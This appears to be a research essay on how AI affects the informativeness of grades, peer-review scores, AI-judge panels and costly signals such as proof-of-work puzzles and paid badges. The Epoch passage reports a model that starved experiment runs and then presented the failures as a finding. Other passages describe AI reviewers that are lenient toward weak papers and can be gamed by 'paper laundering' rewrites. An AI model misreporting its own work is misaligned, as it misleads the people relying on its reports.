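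Teachers' responses probably matter too. In the Midwest, unsupervised work made up half or less of the grade in the typical student's courses before the pandemic, nearly all of it in the fall of 2020, and 50% to 63% after ChatGPT. Most of the return to supervised work came before ChatGPT, so it was not a response to AI, but it limited AI's effect on grades. Instructors can also set harder assignments or mark more strictly without changing the syllabus. In Israel, by contrast, faculty had "barely adjusted", according to Hausman and colleagues, and 40% of those surveyed had not changed their courses.

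Some Israeli courses standardised their grades to a distribution fixed in advance. Grades in these courses showed no significant rise, but they could not have risen whatever students handed in. AI can change who gets the A's without changing how many there are, so average grades are a poor test of whether grades have kept their meaning.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues tested this by asking how well students' scores on university entrance tests predicted their grades. Before the pandemic, 100 extra points on the SAT went with 0.21 more grade points. That link has since weakened across the university, but not detectably more in susceptible courses, so they doubt that AI is the cause. But AI could have weakened the link in all courses, for instance by changing how students prepare for exams, and their comparison wouldn't detect that. The university also stopped requiring test scores from applicants,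 which changed who reports them. In Israel, Hausman and colleagues found that students' rankings became less consistent after ChatGPT.

Potasznik and Haehn (2026), in *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning*, point out that AI can raise or lower grades. A student who uses it undetected may get a high mark for work they don't understand, while a student who is caught may fail despite having learned a good deal. These errors partly cancel in the average, but both make individual grades less informative.

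In interviews for *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (Goutham and Gu, 2026), students described the same gap between marks and learning. The 23 participants were engineering and computing students and recent graduates in India, where companies that recruit on campus often set a minimum grade average. They spoke of using AI to "clear" coursework, meaning to get the marks without necessarily learning the material, although some also used it to learn. They doubted that they were ready for jobs that would expect them to use AI. The study included only people who had used AI in their studies, so the interviews show how AI can weaken a grade but not how often it does. Handwritten exams make up a large part of most Indian course grades, which limits the damage.

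A limit on A's makes this problem harder to see. Suppose 20 strong students in a class of 80 would earn all 20 A's by their own work. If ten weaker classmates submit AI-written essays that the teacher ranks above half of the strong students' essays, the class still has 20 A's, but only ten go to strong students. The grade distribution looks the same as before, and the strong students who worked alone now have a reason to use AI too. In a study that Goutham and Gu cite, Korean engineering students and graduates reported that grading on a curve put those who went without AI at a disadvantage, and that grades stayed stable while learning diverged. A cap can stop teachers from being too generous, but its ranking is only as reliable as the evidence that students did the work themselves, so supervised exams matter more once AI can write the essays.

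## Can AI reviewers tell good work from bad?

Several of the AI models that researchers have tested as judges give high marks to nearly everything. Scientific peer review is a good place to test how well such marks reflect quality, because people and AI judge the same papers. Much of the data comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, which publishes the reviews and scores of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Usually three or four reviewers score each paper out of 10. An area chair, a more senior researcher, then reads the reviews and recommends whether to accept the paper.

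Many of these reviewers already have AI write their reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran Pangram's AI detector on the roughly 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and labelled 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-written. To check for false positives, Emi also ran it on human-written reviews from 2022, and it labelled none of them as fully AI-written. ICLR lets reviewers use AI to correct their grammar, but treats a wholly AI-written review as a possible breach of its ethics code. Some conferences now penalise reviewers who break such rules.

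Fully AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.4, against 4.1 for fully human ones. Emi argues that the averages would match if reviewers used AI only to phrase their own opinions, so many must be letting AI make the judgment too. The gap alone can't prove this, since lenient or rushed reviewers may be the ones who use AI. Emi also cites the economist Alex Imas, who expects a pooling outcome. AI reviews take so little work that they could crowd out human judgment within a few review rounds, and checking whether one is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper.

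### Why AI reviews seemed to favour AI papers

If AI reviewers preferred AI-written papers, authors could raise their scores without improving their research. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for such a preference in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three large AI conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate the share of each text that came from AI, and counted the text as AI-assisted if that share was above 15%. These are the average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

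| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with little or no AI text | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews whether or not AI had helped to write the paper, but the gap was 0.38 points larger for papers it had helped to write. That difference barely changed when Sharma and colleagues controlled for research area.

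The advantage that AI-assisted reviews gave AI-assisted papers shrank to 0.10 points in a comparison of reviews of the same papers. For 10,945 papers with at least one AI-assisted and one human review, the AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher than the human reviews did, and other papers 0.24 points higher. The 0.10-point difference could be chance (p = 0.058).

The likely explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers, whether or not AI helped write them. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality. Where that reviewer gave a 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did. The gap disappeared for good papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weak group and 2.2% of the strong one, so on average they benefited more from this leniency.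 A modest preference for AI writing could still exist, because this last comparison included only 333 AI-assisted papers.

Leniency towards weak papers makes a favourable review less informative. AI-assisted reviews agreed with the final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for human reviews. Among papers that the set-aside reviewer scored 5, just below the usual acceptance line, 92% of the AI-assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision favoured a paper that the conference rejected.

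AI also changes what reviews discuss. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the sentences of ICLR and NeurIPS reviews by topic and found that AI-assisted reviews devote more space to summarising the paper and less to its originality. Bichler and Gopal expect judgements of originality to remain scarce after AI has made technical checks easy.

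### When every paper gets a 7

In all these reviews a person could still overrule the AI. Sharma and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, review papers alone. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews. GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of how human reviewers rated it. This is score compression, a judge's tendency to give good and bad work nearly the same score. If any score above 5 counts as a vote to accept, GPT-4o voted to accept nearly every paper, so its vote had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

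GPT-4o was strict in a different role, that of area chair. Sharma and colleagues gave it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide which to accept. It accepted only 44, all of which were among the 107 that the conference had accepted. Its approval was therefore strong evidence that the conference had accepted a paper, but it had read the human reviews first.

Compressed scores can still be useful. If a judge gives every good paper 6.9 and every bad one 6.6, a reader who knows this can tell them apart, but if the form accepts only whole numbers, both scores become 7 and the difference is lost. A high average is also harmless if readers know about it, but nobody can repair scores that put papers in the wrong order.

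*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, August 2026) reports how GPT-5 and two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, scored 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions. The study used the versions that the human reviewers had seen, since later versions may already fix the faults those reviewers found.

| Reviewer | Average score, 21 accepted papers | Average score, 29 rejected papers | Gap |
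|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 |

GPT-5 reproduced a little over half of the human gap. Rescaling its scores would not make up the difference, because that would also widen the spread within each group. The human gap is about 1.5 times the typical spread among papers with the same outcome, and GPT-5's is about 0.9 times. The open models had no gap to widen. The comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. Each human figure also averages nearly four reviewers, while GPT-5 was a single reviewer.

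GPT-5's criticisms were more useful than its scores. It raised 46% of the problems that human reviewers had treated as essential but only 12% of the minor ones. Its reviews were about 3,400 words long, compared with 450 for a person's. When Fichtl and colleagues adjusted for the number of points each review made, GPT-5 covered about as many of the other reviewers' concerns as a human reviewer did.

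*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) reports a better result for AIPR, Georgantas's own reviewing tool. AIPR uses a model to score a paper on five qualities, such as novelty and rigour, and combines the scores into a mark out of 100. Georgantas fixed the hypotheses in advance and ran the tool with GPT-5.4-mini on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them rejected. A randomly chosen accepted paper outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 87% with the larger GPT-5.4 on 100 of the papers.

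| Group, by AI score | Range of scores | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 44–63 | 90% |
| Second | 64–66 | 77% |
| Third | 67–69 | 45% |
| Fourth | 70–71 | 35% |
| Highest | 72–81 | 18% |

The middle three groups all lie within eight points on a hundred-point scale, yet the share of papers rejected falls from 77% to 35% as the score rises, so even small differences in score are informative. Low scores are also stronger evidence than high ones. The lowest group contains 53 rejected papers and 6 accepted ones, a likelihood ratio of about 9 in favour of rejection. The highest contains 69 accepted papers and 15 rejected ones, a ratio of less than 5 in favour of acceptance. Georgantas recommends using the score only to flag weak papers for a second look.

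Most of the tool's accuracy came from the underlying model, GPT-5.4. A one-paragraph prompt asking the model for a score separated the papers 80% of the time, and the tool's lead over that prompt could be due to chance. The tool had a clearer advantage in consistency. When Georgantas repeated the scoring, a paper's score typically moved by 0.7 points with the tool and 2.8 with the simple prompt. The scale is so compressed that 2.8 points can move a paper from one group to the next.

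### How reliable are the human reviewers?

All these studies measure AI by how well it matches human verdicts, which are themselves unreliable. Georgantas cites experiments at NeurIPS that reviewed the same papers twice and found that a second run would have replaced roughly half of the accepted papers. If a conference accepts 27% of its papers, as ICLR 2026 did, and a second committee rejects half of those and accepts the same number of others, the two committees agree on 73% of all papers. A judge who rejected everything would agree with the first committee just as often, so raw agreement is a poor measure of skill.

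An AI that recognised quality perfectly would therefore still disagree with many decisions. An AI could also match the decisions by reproducing reviewers' shared tastes, such as a liking for fashionable topics. The NeurIPS experiments found that human reviewers reject weak papers fairly reliably but struggle to rank strong ones. Human verdicts are therefore most useful for testing AI on weak papers, which is where Georgantas proposes to use it.

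Newer models might have closed the gap with human reviewers. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which simulates peer review, later added a test of 2026 models on 100 real submissions. GPT-5.5 reproduced 80% of the decisions, but the sample left out borderline papers, which are the hardest to judge. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and a Claude model on 60 papers. The table shows how closely the AI scores in each study followed human scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

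| Study | AI reviewer | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5 | 0.62 |
| Fichtl and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | 0.13 |
| Fichtl and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | −0.01 |
| Baumann and colleagues | GPT-5.1 and Claude | 0.15 |
| Georgantas | GPT-5.4 | 0.60 (by rank) |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 0.53 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.40 |

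The strongest results cluster around 0.6, with no clear gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Noise in the human scores may keep them from going higher. It isn't clear why Baumann and colleagues found so much less agreement, but the software, instructions and papers all differed, and samples of 50 to 100 papers leave room for chance. Baumann and colleagues also compared real reviews of 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that each had at least one human and one AI review. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score 71% of the time. Papers usually had more human reviews than AI ones, which gives the human average an advantage.

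In the newest study, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six models score 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. Leniency depended on the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the papers an average score of 3.95 and recommended 7% of them, while Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 8.08 and recommended 96%. Gemini 4 Argon fell in between, at 6.60 and 80%. The models also disagreed about which papers were better, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. The conference has not yet decided on these papers, so nobody can say which model was right. But an author who wants a favorable review can now choose a lenient model. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

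AI can also help reviewers without giving a verdict. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, covering more than 20,000 reviews, an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts and left the scoring to them. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. According to Li and colleagues, the comments made reviews clearer and easier to act on. This is good evidence that AI can improve a human review, but not that AI's own scores are sound or that the better reviews led to better decisions.

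### Preferring AI's own work

Sharma and colleagues' data come mostly from people who used AI as a helper. The results look different when AI both writes the paper and reviews it unsupervised. Li and colleagues collected 100 human papers and had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics. The models invented their results because running real experiments would have cost too much, and the researchers capped these results so that they looked no more impressive than those in the matching human papers. GPT-5.5 scored the AI-written papers significantly higher, but human judges showed no such preference. GPT-5.5 also kept giving low scores to human papers about risks and fairness, even after several revisions, although human judges found them valuable.

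An author can exploit this preference with little effort. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. The rewriting added no science, but AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. The researchers call this paper laundering. No conference forbids it, because most allow authors to polish their writing with AI. A weak paper is as easy to rewrite as a strong one, so the higher score doesn't distinguish between them.

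AI reviewers give lower scores, however, when told that AI did the work. Leysen and colleagues varied only the AI-use disclosure on each paper. All six models gave lower average scores when the disclosure said the paper was entirely AI-written than when it said no AI was involved. Disclosing help with writing or code made no significant difference. Together, the two findings suggest that an author judged by AI does best by using it heavily and disclosing little, although no study has tested both effects on the same papers.

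Outside peer review, models still produce work that people would reject, and they may not notice its faults. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its experiment so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported the failures as a discovery about those models. A model asked to approve its own work may confidently accept work that a human colleague would send back. These results come from one organisation's tasks, and models may do better on other kinds of work.

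### What ten AI approvals are worth

Leysen and colleagues paid 5.8 cents per review, so ten favourable AI reviews cost less than a dollar. As with the shop's two testers, the more the reviewers' errors overlap, the less evidence of quality each extra approval adds.

The formula for how much less comes from survey statistics. Suppose each verdict equals the paper's true quality plus an error, all errors have the same variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average of n verdicts then has an error variance of

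v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

With independent errors, the average of m verdicts would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent verdicts that the panel is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Ten verdicts with r = 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more judges barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 3 verdicts are worth | 10 verdicts are worth | 100 verdicts are worth | Ceiling |
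|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between judges. If a misleading chart fools all ten judges, their average score will be wrong too. The formula also leaves out any bias that the judges share on every paper. If a hundred reviewers all score two points too high, their average will also be two points too high.

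*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven developers were, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority answer of 100 people treated as correct. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same skill. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

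Other measurements vary with the task. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product data for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten open models pick the better of two AI answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reported the highest figure. It had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones.

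| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 | about 0.65 | 1.5 |

The figure for résumés is probably too high, because when the human rater misjudged a résumé, all 20 models appear to have made the same error. Kim and colleagues' better-known result comes from multiple-choice tests, where two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. That is a rate of agreement, so it can't be used as r in the formula.

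In peer review, Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. After controlling for human scores, the AI reviewers' scores still correlate 0.48 with each other, so ten AI reviewers would provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. This estimate assumes that any remaining agreement between the AI reviewers is shared error, but some of it could reflect real quality that the human reviewers missed.

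The shop's tester in the worked example had a likelihood ratio of 4. If ten such testers made independent errors and all approved a product, their combined ratio would be about a million. If their errors correlate at 0.6, they count as about 1.6 independent testers, and a rough estimate of the combined ratio is 4 to the power of 1.6, or about 9. If 30% of products are good, ten approvals raise the chance that a product is good to about 79%, compared with 63% after one approval.

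Mixing models from different developers helps a little. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with new instructions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the family, the instruction style or the training run did not get rid of shared errors. The problem may grow as models improve, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when they come from different companies.

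A judge's independence is useful only if the judge can tell good work from bad. Llama 4 Scout's scores had almost no correlation with the human ones, but including it in a panel would add only noise. Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated a job market in which companies rank applicants with AI. Among the AI arrangements they compared, companies hired the best people when each used one of the latest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

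Shared errors hurt the applicants. In another simulation, 20 companies each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent and random. Some of those rejected everywhere were surely unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom the models misjudged had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

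## Do proof-of-work puzzles, fees and quotas restore meaning?

If messages carry little information because producing them takes no effort or money, one remedy is to make senders spend something again. This idea has the longest history in email. Sending an email has always been nearly free, so unsolicited bulk email (spam) can be profitable even when almost nobody answers it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have looked for a requirement that would stop spammers without bothering anyone else. Senders can be made to spend computing time or money, or they can face a limit that makes them choose what to send.

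### How a puzzle puts a price on a message

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle before the recipient's computer accepted a message. The idea came after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They chose computing time over a fee because they did not want a note to a friend to cost as much as a postage stamp. This approach is now called proof of work. The puzzle must take moderate effort to solve and very little to check, and solving a thousand puzzles must take about a thousand times as long as solving one.

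Their simplest puzzle uses square roots. Suppose the sender needs a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Trying numbers in turn leads to 6, whose square is 36, and the recipient can check it with one multiplication. If a prime of about 300 digits replaces 23, the best known method takes roughly a thousand multiplications, but checking still takes one. The sender derives the puzzle from the message, the time and the recipient's address, so the solution is useless for any other email.

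Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997, uses a hash function instead. A hash function turns any text into a string of bits (zeros and ones) that looks random, and changing one character changes the whole string. In *Hashcash* (Back, 2002), the sender starts with a line of text containing the recipient's address, the date and some random characters. The sender's computer adds a number to the line and computes the hash, changing the number until the hash begins with k zero bits. The recipient's computer hashes the finished line once, then checks the address, the date and a list of lines already used.

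Each bit is equally likely to be a zero or a one, so a try succeeds with probability 1/2^k and the sender needs 2^k tries on average, or about a million when k = 20. *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) points out that verification takes only one try. Adding another zero doubles the sender's average work without adding to the recipient's. The chance that a sender still has no answer after t times the average number of tries is about e^−t, so about one sender in twenty needs more than three times the average.

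A solved puzzle shows that the sender thought this message to this person was worth some computing time, not that the message is true or the product is good. It helps the recipient only if spammers would not think their messages were worth that computing time.

### What price would have stopped spam?

The answer depends on how much a spam email earns, and Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured this in *Spamalytics*. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and altered some of its emails so the links led to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. According to the *Spamalytics* slides, the pharmacy campaign consisted of 347,590,389 emails. Only 28 recipients tried to buy anything, and their orders would have totaled $2,731.88.

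The campaign took in $7.86 per million emails, so a charge of $8 per million would have exceeded its revenue, even before the spammer's other costs. Someone who sends 60 emails a day would pay about 18 cents a year at that rate.

Spammers who paid others to deliver their emails already faced a higher price. Kanich and colleagues cite a market rate of just under $80 per million emails, about ten times what the emails earned. A spammer who sold the advertised drugs on a 50% commission would have needed delivery to be twenty times cheaper to break even. The Storm botnet kept sending these emails anyway, so the researchers suspect its operators were advertising for themselves and paid nobody for delivery.

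A price that deters one spam campaign may not deter another, and Kanich and colleagues caution against applying their figures elsewhere. A fraudster who takes thousands of dollars from each victim can afford to pay far more per message than a pharmacy can. But the measurement does show that a tiny price would have been enough to deter at least some spam, if anyone could have collected it.

### Stolen machines and slow ones

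Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how long each puzzle would have to take to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that running a PC cost a spammer about $1 a day, and that a serious spammer would want to earn another $1 a day from each machine. They thought advertisers of high-profit products might pay as much as 0.1 cents per email, so a machine would bring in that $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day. Limiting it to 2,000 would require each puzzle to take 43 seconds. The average computer sent about 60 genuine emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so its owner would need 43 minutes of computing a day.

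The 0.1-cent estimate relied on newspaper reports suggesting that about 0.003% of spam emails led to a sale. Storm's rate was around 370 times lower. Putting Storm's revenue into Laurie and Clayton's calculation cuts the required puzzle time from 43 seconds to about a third of a second, which hardly anyone would notice. Against spammers who buy their own computers, puzzles look much more promising than the 2004 estimate implied.

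But Storm's operators hijacked computers instead of buying them. Laurie and Clayton had also anticipated this, since viruses were already giving spammers control of other people's machines. If a million hijacked machines sent all the world's spam, cutting it to 1% of genuine email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. Each puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds, and the average honest user would need nearly six hours of computing every day. A hijacked machine that solves puzzles in the background is also harder to detect than one that sends out viruses.

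In Storm's pharmacy campaign, 31,348 hijacked machines sent an average of about 11,000 of the observed emails each over 19 days. At 43 seconds per puzzle, that many emails would have taken each machine five and a half days of computing. A machine switched on for a third of the time could have managed it, and its owner would have paid for the electricity. This is a rough estimate because the machines may have sent other spam as well.

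Honest users also differ widely from the average. Laurie and Clayton examined about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that their limits would have obstructed between 5% and 13% of genuine senders in some hours, because people send email in bursts. Devices differed too. A puzzle that took ten seconds on a fast desktop computer could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organiser. Researchers had designed puzzles that depend on memory speed rather than processor speed, which narrowed the gap between fast and slow machines to about a factor of four.

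Back objected that senders need to solve a puzzle only when they contact someone for the first time. Dwork and Naor had similarly suggested that recipients keep a list of correspondents whose mail arrives without a puzzle. Laurie (2004), in a mailing-list reply titled *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the figures but said it would bring many complications. Back's rule would spare most honest users, but it would also spare a spammer who has taken over the computer of somebody on the list. Storm did collect email addresses from the hard drives of the computers it infected.

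Charging money would have avoided the problem of slow computers, but collecting it was impractical. At one cent per email, the world's genuine email would have cost $91 billion a year, according to Laurie and Clayton's slides. At Storm's break-even price, the total would have been about $72 million, but nobody had a way to collect thousandths of a cent from strangers. A few large email providers eventually contained most spam with machine-learning filters and records of each sender's behaviour, according to the cryptocurrency site Nakamoto. Hashcash had more influence on Bitcoin, which adopted the same kind of puzzle, than on email.

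### Puzzles against AI scrapers

Puzzles returned in 2025 as a defence against scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to supply AI systems. Small sites can struggle with the traffic. In *Anubis* (2026), from Ramblings of a Tampa engineer, the owner of a hobby site for video-game statistics reports that requests rose from 50,000 to more than 4 million a day. Like many others, the owner turned to Anubis, free software that makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before the site will load.

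Anubis counts zeros in base 16, so each extra zero makes the puzzle sixteen times harder. Zakaria (2026) estimates in *Who does Anubis actually stop?* that a dedicated program can try 50 million numbers a second, while the code in a visitor's browser can try half a million. The last row of the table applies the same speeds to a harder setting.

| Zeros required | Average tries | Dedicated program | Visitor's browser |
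|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the default) | 65,536 | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 20 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 0.3 seconds | 34 seconds |

This is the reverse of what Spence's model requires. The honest visitor's computer works a hundred times longer on each puzzle than the scraper's, so any puzzle hard enough to hinder a scraper will drive people away first. Including page loading, people wait one to five seconds at the default setting, according to Zakaria. If Anubis sites require a million solutions a day and each makes a person wait two seconds, people spend a combined total of about 23 years waiting every year.

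Anubis also requires less work per page from visitors who read more, which Dwork and Naor ruled out. By default, one solution lets a visitor in for a week, however many pages they read. Suppose a person reads three pages in that week and a scraper copies 10,000. Per page, the person's computer spends more than 300,000 times as long on the puzzle as the scraper's. In *Anubis*, Ormandy calculated in August 2025 that a machine Google lends out free could solve enough puzzles in six minutes for a week's access to 11,508 sites, roughly the number using the software at the time.

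Yet Anubis did stop many scrapers at first, because its puzzle runs in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and the most common scrapers could not run it. Computing costs were not the reason. Duke University Libraries, in *impact of bots*, gave the same explanation for adopting the software in June 2025. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, the launch post from January 2025, acknowledges that a scraper able to solve the puzzle gets in, because by then it is in effect a browser. So Anubis tested whether a visitor's software could run JavaScript, and a scraper's programmers had to add that ability only once.

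The Linux news site LWN warned in July 2025 that the proof-of-work tool Anubis might not keep its lead over scrapers, and a month later the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that scrapers had adapted, according to the encyclopedia article *Anubis (software)*. Ryabitsev-Prime, of the Linux kernel's site kernel.org, found bots solving puzzles at a difficulty of five zeros and thought only extremely patient people would put up with six. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a test of seven commercial puzzle-solving services and six AI agents. The test found website challenges in general broadly ineffective. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) notes that Anubis's documentation recommends puzzles only as a supplement to stronger checks, such as examining the technical traces a browser leaves.

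Laurie and Clayton worried that criminals would steal processing power. The puzzles on today's websites are so easy that scrapers have little need to do so, but hijacked machines are useful to them for another reason. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the operators of Aisuru, a network of at least 700,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices, rent many of them to services that make a customer's traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Experts told the site that scrapers gathering data for AI are increasing demand for these services. A home internet address is valuable to scrapers because a site that blocks it may be blocking a real reader.

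### Paying to be noticed

Faster computers make proof-of-work puzzles easier to solve, but they don't lower a fee. KrebsOnSecurity reported that in 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, was testing a system that lets publishers charge AI crawlers for each page, with no discount for volume. The system can charge only the crawlers it recognises, so a scraper whose traffic looks like a household's pays nothing.

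Job markets offer better evidence on what a payment can reveal, because a worker has to be identifiable to be hired. LaMontagne's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* describes two field experiments by Prasanna Parasurama, Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Diego Urraca. In one, freelancers on an online platform could "boost" an application by bidding coins, the platform's currency, for one of three places at the top of an employer's list. The researchers randomly chose which employers saw a label showing that the applicant had paid.

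Boosting raised an application's chance of success by 40.8%, which would turn a 2% chance into 2.8%. About four-fifths of the gain came from appearing at the top of the list, so workers were mostly paying for attention. Employers who saw no label also favoured the boosted applications, without knowing that anyone had paid. The remaining fifth came from the label, which is the part that worked as a signal.

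The signal seems to have been accurate. Workers who boosted were more active and more in demand than others, and they boosted only 17–18% of their applications, presumably where they thought their chances were best. Employers who saw the labels were also more likely to rehire the same worker. Rehiring is better evidence of a good match than the first hire, because by then the employer has seen the work.

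The other experiment began with a free signal that had stopped working. Freelancers could state how many hours a week they had available, and 88.6% claimed more than 30, however busy they were. Even if half of all workers really had the time and all of them said so, 77% of the busy ones must have made the same claim, so its likelihood ratio would be only 1.3. Employers who invited workers marked as fully available were barely more likely to have their invitations accepted.

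The researchers then offered workers in some technical fields an "Available Now" badge for two coins a week, or about $0.30. The badge had no effect on search rankings, so employers could respond only to the information in it. The experiment ran for ten weeks, covered 84,425 employers and 243,126 workers, and again randomized which employers could see the badge. Those who saw it sent more invitations, got more positive replies and signed 2.6% more contracts. The badge also raised a worker's chance of an invitation by about 4.8% each time an employer saw the profile.

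Some of the extra contracts may have displaced contracts with employers who couldn't see the badge, because both groups were hiring from the same pool of workers. The gain from showing the badge to all employers could therefore be smaller than 2.6%. Two years after the experiment, workers with the badge were getting about 50% more invitations than those without. The people who rented it had been getting more invitations before it existed, so that figure doesn't measure the badge's effect. But it suggests that the badge had kept its meaning, unlike the free indicator, even though nearly 40% of active workers had rented one by the end of the ten weeks.

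### What a price reveals

The thirty-cent badge can signal availability even though anyone on the platform could afford it. A worker with a free week gains a lot from invitations, but a busy worker gains almost nothing from invitations they will turn down, so even thirty cents is too much. The badge therefore sorts workers by how much they want to be contacted, which is nearly the same as how available they are. If the platform sold an "Excellent Programmer" badge for the same price, bad programmers would want it at least as much as good ones and would buy it.

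A payment can still reveal ability if somebody checks ability later. Suppose a job brings $100 in profit to whoever gets it, and an employer who notices an application hires a strong candidate 20% of the time and a weak one 2% of the time. Being noticed is then worth $20 to the strong candidate and $2 to the weak one. At any fee between $2 and $20, only strong candidates pay. In general, if the job is worth V and the chances of passing the later check are g for good candidates and b for bad ones, the fee works if it lies between

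b × V and g × V.

Everyone pays the same fee, so it separates candidates by how much they stand to gain, the kind of difference Penn and Számadó emphasised.

Parasurama and colleagues explain the success of boosts in much this way. A weak applicant who pays for a place at the top still has to compete with better ones in the interviews, so the money is probably wasted. Without a later check, b equals g, and a fee attracts either everybody or nobody. The fee is therefore most useful to an employer who selects well but has too many applications to read. It adds little for a buyer who cannot judge quality even after looking closely.

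AI can make a fee worse at screening out weak applicants even if the fee stays the same. If chatbot coaching in remote interviews gets 15% of weak candidates the job, being noticed is worth $15 to them. Only fees between $15 and $20 then separate them from strong candidates, and an employer who still charges $5 hears from both. Similarly, if a conference relied on an AI reviewer as lenient as the most lenient one that Leysen and colleagues tested, a submission fee would deter hardly any weak papers, because nearly all of their authors would expect to get in.

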